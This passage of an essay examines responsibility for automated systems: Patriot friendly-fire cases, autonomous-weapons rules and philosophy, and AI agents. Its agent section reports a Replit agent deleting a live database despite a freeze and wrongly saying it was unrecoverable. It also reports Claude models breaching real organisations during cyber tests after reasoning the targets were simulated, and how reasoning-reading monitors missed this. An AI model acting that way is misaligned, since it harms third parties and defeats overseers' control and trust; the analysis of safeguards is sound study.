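| Automatic, launchers on standby | Nothing happens | Somebody brings a launcher to ready |

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare them, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Since there was no ballistic missile, the interceptor's own seeker locked onto an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

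Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. One battery reported it to the command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same aircraft and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The reports seemed to confirm one another, although all of them misidentified the same aircraft. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile, and the Post does not report how long they had to decide.

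The two accounts lead to different judgements about responsibility. If the command centre ordered a launch, a human made that decision on false information, and the question is whether that person should have known better. If Hawley is right, no human decided to fire, because the system carried out a different order from the one the director gave.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. A reprimand would have made the director a plausible moral crumple zone, especially since the commanders' own safeguard had turned a routine order into a launch.

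### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, about one for every 20,000 missions, but they made up two of the eleven targets it engaged.

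The panel found three main weaknesses. The encrypted IFF signal worked very poorly, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it after training exercises had shown the problem. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace full of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

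Hawley agrees about the problem but doubts that more human control is easy to provide. American air defences already had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he writes, a "warm body" at the control station could satisfy the requirement. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Similar incidents still occurred in tests when operators met situations they had not practised.

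People can also misread a system that is working. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defences, examines Patriot alongside the destruction of three airliners, including Iran Air Flight 655. The USS *Vincennes* shot it down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

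### The rules in late 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which states that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle applies to a weapon's whole life, from design to use. Like the others, it is not legally binding, and it does not specify which person is accountable or how much control that person needs.

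Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted a conference in Geneva in November 2026 to start negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States in particular. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of the year.

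The United States sets out its policy in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials, though the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend a site against sudden or massed attacks, a role close to Patriot's.

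In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). Commanders at every level remain personally accountable under the memorandum (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The new version was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued it. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego).

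The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an "Autonomous Warfare Command" in September (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An internal memo had set deadlines for it by early December (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Congress may make the word "appropriate" more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft of the annual defence bill. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon,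 which would keep a person in the position Petrov held in 1983.

The draft would not have settled the Patriot cases by itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already supervise and stop the system, but they had no good reason to think it was wrong. Records of the targeting logic would have helped the investigators more than the crew.

A definition of autonomous weapons may also be too narrow if it covers only the drone or missile that strikes the target. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the rules should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. In the Tornado's case, the interceptor worked perfectly, but the aircraft had been misclassified.

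### The argument that nobody would be responsible

Patriot's engineers wrote its classification rules by hand, so an investigator could later read them and judge them too broad. Investigators may not be able to do this with a system that learns its own rules. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that the makers and users of learning machines would increasingly be unable to predict or control them, and so could not fairly be blamed for what the machines did. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons.

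Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. It does so deliberately, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. With no pilot, those who might be responsible are the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft and the aircraft itself.

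The two philosophers' arguments can be combined as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers and commanders of a learning weapon lack that control and foresight over what it does.
3. The weapon itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Sparrow then adds the premise that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, partly out of respect for the dead and their families. If the first four steps are right, using such weapons is wrong, even if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

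### Foreseeing the risk without foreseeing the act

Premise 1 is plausible, but it does not specify what a person has to foresee. A drunk driver cannot predict which pedestrian they will hit, and may be unable to control the car by the time of the crash. They still deserve blame, because they could foresee the danger when they started driving. Similarly, a commander who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour is responsible for taking that risk.

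Often the commander can even estimate it. Suppose, using the Patriot figures as a rough guide, that a system mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for an enemy. The probability of at least one such mistake in 41,000 flights, if each is independent, is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^41,000 ≈ 0.87

Nobody could have predicted the loss of that particular Tornado, but anyone who knew the error rate and the number of flights should have expected to lose an aircraft. The Army might still accept that risk to protect its troops from missiles, but it could not then claim that the loss was unforeseeable. In 2003 nobody had measured such a rate in combat, although the Army and its allies had a strong hint of the risk from poor IFF performance in exercises.

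This reply weakens the argument but does not defeat it. A commander may have tested the weapon, limited its use and had good grounds to expect it to behave lawfully. If it then kills surrendering soldiers, the commander has not been reckless. Even a reckless commander seems less guilty than one who deliberately bombs prisoners. So an act can be very serious without anyone deserving blame in proportion to it.

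Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that people already accept that nobody may be at fault when a well-maintained missile goes astray and kills civilians. Sparrow replies that a stray missile does not choose its target, and that when a machine does choose, the killing is more like an act than an accident. The strength of this reply depends on whether the machine really has reasons of its own. A classifier that confuses a raised white flag with a rifle is more like the stray missile.

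### Commanders and what they should have known

The objection to premise 2 draws on military law, which already holds officers responsible for acts they did not order. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The commander need not have predicted the particular crime. An officer whose learning weapon had already attacked civilians twice would have little basis for claiming that a third attack was unexpected.

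But the doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly. It requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which a machine may not have. The duty to punish also makes little sense for software. And the commander may have had no warning before the first unexpected attack. Legislators could write a similar rule for weapons, making it an offence to deploy one without adequate testing or to keep using it after signs of danger. That would punish the commander's own negligence without treating the weapon as a criminal.

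Premise 2 is also too strong, because people can partly control a learning system. Engineers can freeze the system after training so that it does not change in the field. They can test it on thousands of cases, limit where and for how long it operates, and withdraw it if it performs badly. These measures give the people who choose them some control over the rate and kinds of error, though they do not make individual decisions predictable. The premise is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning in combat, or one sent into conditions that its tests did not cover.

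In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for everything a weapon does. Like the American rule that commanders remain personally accountable, this ensures that there is somebody to question, but accepting the blame does not give a person more control. An officer who agrees to take the blame for a weapon they can neither inspect nor refuse would still be a scapegoat.

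### The machine as a subordinate

Most critics accept premise 3, at least for present machines. Sparrow defends it by arguing that we can hold an agent responsible only if we can punish or reward it, and that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Destroying a faulty drone does not satisfy people in the way a soldier's conviction might.

Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that such machines do not bear responsibility but denies that they act alone. He describes them as limited agents that pursue goals humans set, under rules humans chose and can change. A military robot and its commander, or an automated car and the company that updates it, are therefore collaborating, with the human in charge. On this view, the machine's lack of responsibility does not imply that no one is responsible, because the question should be who leads the collaboration.

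Nyholm's account fits the way armies use these systems. People decided to use Patriot to defend Kuwait. Officers chose the site, the operating mode and the rules on firing, and they changed the launcher settings after the Tornado's loss. The account also explains why people look for a human to hold responsible even when nobody pressed a button.

But being in charge is a role, and the person in it may lack control or knowledge. The tactical director led the collaboration on 2 April in an obvious sense, yet by Hawley's account the machine turned the director's order into something else. There were also several leaders, since the crew, the battalion and the officers who wrote the firing doctrine each had authority over part of the process. Nyholm's view indicates where to start looking for the responsible person, but it does not establish that the person found there deserves blame.

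The Patriot cases, like the known weakness in TCAS, show that a responsibility gap can arise without machine learning. The system's rules were fixed, and its makers could have foreseen that its broad criteria would cover friendly aircraft, yet no one was punished for the three deaths. Removing learning software from weapons would not solve that problem.

### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four things that can go missing when people rely on such systems, and the Patriot cases contain some of each:

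| Gap | What is missing | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame or punishment | Central Command found no negligence over the Tornado and disciplined nobody in either case. |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part in an action to others | The Tornado crew could explain that the display showed a missile, but not why the computer had classified the aircraft as one. |
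| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | Central Command took more than twenty months to release its F/A-18 findings, which did not explain the confusion. |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to prevent harm | Exercises had exposed the weakness of IFF, and Hawley had warned about automation, but the problems remained. |

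A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Compensation without proof of fault would help a victim's family but would not explain the death. Punishing the tactical director might have filled the culpability gap, at least in appearance, but it might also have given the Army less reason to examine its operating mode. The Washington Post reported that White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible and did not want them punished. He could still reasonably have wanted a full explanation.

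Active responsibility seems the most important of the four for weapons, because it concerns what people do before anyone dies. It is also the easiest to neglect, because inquiries start from a particular accident and work backwards, and a warning in a 1992 working paper attracts little attention until the accident has happened.

### Tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Many governments liked the phrase but did not agree on what made control meaningful. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and they have made that process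 their own.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If an army has good reason to spare surrendering soldiers, the weapon should hold its fire when soldiers surrender. It should also behave differently when the facts change, so a system that happens to hit only lawful targets but would have fired the same way at a school bus does not meet the condition.

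The second condition, tracing, is that the system's action must be traceable to at least one person, such as a designer, commander or operator, who understands what the system can do and its likely effects. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Being in a position to understand these things is enough, so people cannot escape responsibility by choosing not to learn about the system.

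Having a person approve each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. For example, an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not improve tracking if they cannot tell whether the light is correct.

The Patriot crew's reason for firing was to protect themselves and nearby troops from missiles, but they had an equally strong reason not to kill allied airmen. The computer responded to the first reason through the shape of the Tornado's flight path and to the second mainly through the IFF signal. Once that signal failed, little else in the system could show that the aircraft was friendly. Tracking is a property of the whole system, including the crew, so the system might still have met the tracking condition if a better-informed crew had recognized the aircraft as friendly. It failed the condition because the crew had only one radio relay and a minute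 to decide.

The F/A-18 case is an even clearer failure if Hawley's account is right. Commanders put the launchers on standby to give themselves time to think before firing. But the system responded only to the launchers' status, so when the director changed it in order to be prepared, the system fired, which defeated the purpose of the safeguard.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably does not meet the tracing condition. They knew how to operate the system and understood that firing would kill, but they had learned to trust its classifications and had not learned when those classifications fail. Officers and engineers further back in the chain are better candidates, because they knew, or could have found out, that the classification criteria were generic and that the sky over Iraq would be full of friendly aircraft. Hawley understood the risk but had no authority over how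 the Army used the system.

So the theory moves attention away from the control station, much as the RAF board did. It helps less in deciding how much blame the people behind the system deserve. If a dozen officials could each have understood part of the danger and none understood all of it, it is hard to say whether the tracing condition is met. The conditions also come in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no threshold below which control stops being meaningful.

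### Four properties for engineers

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) translated the theory into design requirements in *Meaningful Human Control*. They used automated cars and software for hiring as their examples, but the four properties apply readily to Patriot:

| Property | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Designers and users define the situations in which the system may acceptably operate, and it stays within them. | Its automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the Army used it under tens of thousands of friendly flights. |
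| People and machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other. | By Hawley's account, the director thought that "ready" meant prepare, while for the batteries it meant fire. |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. | The crew could hold fire, but had about a minute and too little information to know that they should. |
| Clear links connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. | The inquiries linked the Tornado's loss to criteria, rules and training that no single person controlled. |

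The third property is close to the HAVEit engineers' rule for cars. The first adds a requirement that an organisation decide in advance where its system should not operate at all. An engineer can also test some of these properties before an accident. For instance, asking ten tactical directors what would happen if they brought the launchers to ready would quickly have exposed a mismatch if any of them answered wrongly.

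Applying these properties still requires judgement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe them as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A military could formally satisfy the first property by setting very wide operating limits, just as it could satisfy "positive human control" with a person who is present but exercises no judgement.

### Does control defeat the purpose?

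Armies want autonomous weapons largely for situations where people are too slow or cannot communicate with the weapon. Critics of meaningful human control argue that it would remove this advantage. If a person has to understand and approve each attack, the weapon cannot act faster than that person, and an enemy can stop it by jamming the radio link.

The aftermath of the second Patriot shooting supports the objection. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve each engagement. Hawley explains that an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time for this. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but in effect it took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles for the batteries to engage. In a large attack, operators who insisted on checking every target could let some missiles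 through, and Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is necessary in such cases.

But people can exercise control before the urgent moment. The Army could have narrowed the missile criteria, loaded the missing IFF codes and trained crews on false alarms. Planners could have routed aircraft away from the batteries, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this purpose. None of these steps would have delayed the interception of a real ballistic missile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions allow this kind of control, so the objection is stronger against a rule that a human must approve every shot than against their theory.

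Control in advance works best when people can describe the targets before launch. A battery that defends a fixed place against ballistic missiles comes close to meeting this condition, because such missiles fly in a distinctive way and are never friendly civilians. Describing the targets is harder for a weapon that searches a wide area for soldiers for hours, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded between launch and attack, or a family may move into the targeted building. The commander who launched the weapon may understand it very well but know nothing about the people it finds.

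For that weapon, control and autonomy do conflict. Its makers could build it to recognise surrender, but they would have to show that this works on people who are frightened, half hidden or carrying a wounded friend. Until they can, meaningful human control requires either a person who looks at the target or a decision not to send the weapon. Either choice gives up some of the speed and independence that made the military want the weapon.

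## Software agents that act beyond their instructions

People who use software agents set a goal and leave the agent to choose most of the steps, so they may not know what it will encounter. A commander who launches a long-range weapon can face a more serious version of this problem. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

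A coding agent works in a loop. The user describes a task in ordinary language. A language model writes a plan and requests a tool, such as a command that searches a database. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. This continues until the model finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts. The program can also hold an action until the user approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by default, but users can switch on automatic approval.

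A permission check is part of the program, so the command does not run until the user agrees. An instruction such as "change nothing" is part of the text the model reads. The model usually follows it, but the instruction alone cannot stop a change if the agent still has access to the database.

### The database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's account, repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day of the project, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

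Just before the deletion, the agent's database queries had returned nothing. An empty result can mean that data are missing or that the query is faulty, but neither justified going against the user's instruction and deleting data during a freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". A language model can give a plausible account of its own conduct whether or not the account is accurate, so the agent's claim that it panicked is weak evidence of what went wrong.

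The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then did. SaaStr calls this deception, though it adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That lack of information would explain the false answer at least as well.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted responsibility. He wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The agent also apologized, but it could not give him a refund. SaaStr partly accepted a share of the fault, because it had never considered that the test and live versions of its app might use the same database.

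Replit then separated the test and live databases and restricted the agent to the test database by default. This protected live data where eleven warnings had failed, because the agent no longer had authority over the live database. According to Replit's current documentation, changes made during development do not directly alter live data. Replit also made backups easier to restore and began work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr pointed out that such a mode still does not enforce a freeze once the agent resumes making changes.

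### Real systems in a simulated test

In the second case, humans had given the agents a false description of their environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had entered the systems of three real organisations during "capture the flag" exercises. Anthropic uses these exercises to test new models, which have to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, the connection was open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could search.

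In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident from January 2026. The company has examined that one less closely. In the other three, the models differed in how they treated the signs that their targets were real:

| Model | How its written reasoning described the targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong evidence | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, entered a security company's database and carried on |
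| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Copied a real company's user data, deleted records and carried on |
| Internal research model | Parts of a complete copy of the internet | Entered outside systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |

Mythos 5 had the most evidence that the internet it was using was real. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic later showed the results from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had identified only 1 per cent as real.

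The researchers also restarted the run from selected points with altered evidence. From one of these points, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model took the harmful step about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon that route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, and 40 per cent if three of the model's own turns came in between. The nine operators in Toulouse also continued a task after the reason for it had gone, but this does not show that the behaviour had a similar cause.

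At one point a researcher asked the model how likely it was that the target was real, and it answered 5 per cent and carried on. Even if that figure had been right, stopping would have been the better choice, because an attack on a real company plainly does more than nineteen times as much harm as a needlessly abandoned test.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. The models had evidence that it was, so a model that stopped and reported this would have corrected a human mistake. Instead, Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records, months after the first one.

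In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had called the systems simulated in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It was promising to fix things, not admitting legal liability, and it also listed checks that Irregular could have made. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

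Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the redesign. A monitor now blocks an attempt to leave a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Prompts must state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone has connected the environment to the internet by mistake. The monitor matters more than the wording, because clear instructions did not stop the agent in Lemkin's case.

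### How closely people supervise agents

Nobody was watching the tests as they ran, and each took between about 10 and 34 hours. Ordinary users supervise more closely, and their habits change with experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study found two trends in Claude Code that seem to contradict each other:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
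| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Users who approve each step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a step instead, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise agents, not a loss of interest in supervising them. That is plausible, but the study counted interruptions without measuring how many mistakes users caught or missed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

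People are less involved in more complex tasks. Among businesses and developers that build their own agents on Claude, some human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The agent partly makes up for the reduced involvement by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. However, an agent can only ask about doubts it recognises, and Mythos 5 had explained its doubts away.

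All these figures come from one company's products, mostly from programming, where a user can test the result. They also date from a period when the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Why more requests can mean less control

An agent that asks permission for every step uses up the user's attention, which makes this design less safe than it looks. Because most requests are harmless, approving them without reading is nearly always right, and users learn to do it. The operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine ignored its error messages for much the same reason.

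Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and its user has ten minutes for approvals. If the agent asks every time, the user has 0.6 seconds per request, too little to read it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the agent asks only about those, the user has 75 seconds for each of eight requests. This difference explains why Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action. The company sells agents and so has an interest in fewer interruptions, but Bainbridge's objection to human monitoring leads to the same conclusion.

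The alternatives fail in different ways:

| Safeguard | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The user can refuse any step | The user stops reading |
| Approval of high-stakes steps only | The user has time to think | Somebody has to identify those steps correctly in advance |
| Reversible actions, through backups or test copies | The user can undo a mistake later | Nobody can recall leaked data or a sent message |
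| An automatic monitor that blocks actions | It works as fast as the agent | It can make mistakes of its own |

Whether an action is reversible depends on the system around it. Deleting SaaStr's database would have been permanent without a backup, and the user nearly treated it as permanent because the agent told him it was. Users therefore need a way to check, without relying on the agent, whether data can be recovered.

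A monitor should not depend on the agent's account of events. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, one type that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but the company already knew about the cases in the test.

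Backups and restricted access should come first, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. Approval is then needed only for the few steps these measures cannot make safe.

### The airline and its chatbot

If these safeguards fail, anyone who loses money has to find someone to claim it from. Jake Moffatt made such a claim in Canada over a chatbot that could answer questions but not take actions. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused it.

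In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for the whole site, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

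The tribunal applied the principle of human responsibility without difficulty, but its well-known ruling does not bind other courts and leaves several questions open. Sookman (2024), a lawyer, reads it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Rivers held the airline liable for negligence because it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not decide whether a disclaimer would have protected it. The chatbot's developer was not a party, so the tribunal also did not decide whether a deployer, the business that puts a system to use, can recover its loss from the company that built it.

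### The European Union's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes its developers, like other manufacturers, liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. Some states may miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

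The manufacturer can be the developer of an AI system or a company that sells it under its own name. According to the recitals of the European Union's directive, whoever designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This closes the responsibility gap for compensation, but not for blame. A manufacturer can avoid liability if legal requirements caused the defect, a defence similar to the one that protected the makers of TCAS in Spain.

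The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can contest either presumption.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain losses. If it had applied to the cases in this section, it would have helped none of the victims:

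| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| SaaStr's deleted records | No, because a business used the data |
| The break-in at the security company | No, because only individuals can claim |
| Moffatt's air fare | No, because it was a purely financial loss |
| A private person's only copies of family photographs, deleted by a defective agent | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |

Most of what agents do today is office work, so much of the harm they cause will fall outside the directive. Who pays then depends on the contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that under the bank JPMorgan's terms, clients bear the losses an AI agent causes them. The directive forbids such terms only for the losses it covers.

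The law also leaves courts to decide how much responsibility the user bears. The manufacturer owes the victim the same compensation even if another party's mistake contributed to the damage, but may owe less if the victim was partly at fault. A court might reduce compensation for someone who switched on automatic approval and lost their photographs, but it might not, because the recitals count a foreseeable lapse of concentration as part of a product's normal use.

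The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It could have applied to deployers as well as developers. The European Commission's proposal of September 2022 would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes the Commission's reason for giving it up, "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. A European Parliament committee had also called it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

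Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the incidents of 2026 to renewed calls for a liability law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split. The earlier proposal would have made fault easier to prove but would not have specified how much care each party owes.

Suppose a bookkeeper's software agent deletes a client's accounts. The bookkeeper had switched on automatic approval, a software company had sold the agent with access to the live files, and another company had trained the model that failed to follow an instruction. The client can probably sue the bookkeeper, because they have a contract. Whether the bookkeeper can pass the loss on depends on national law, the terms the software company wrote, and records the two companies hold.
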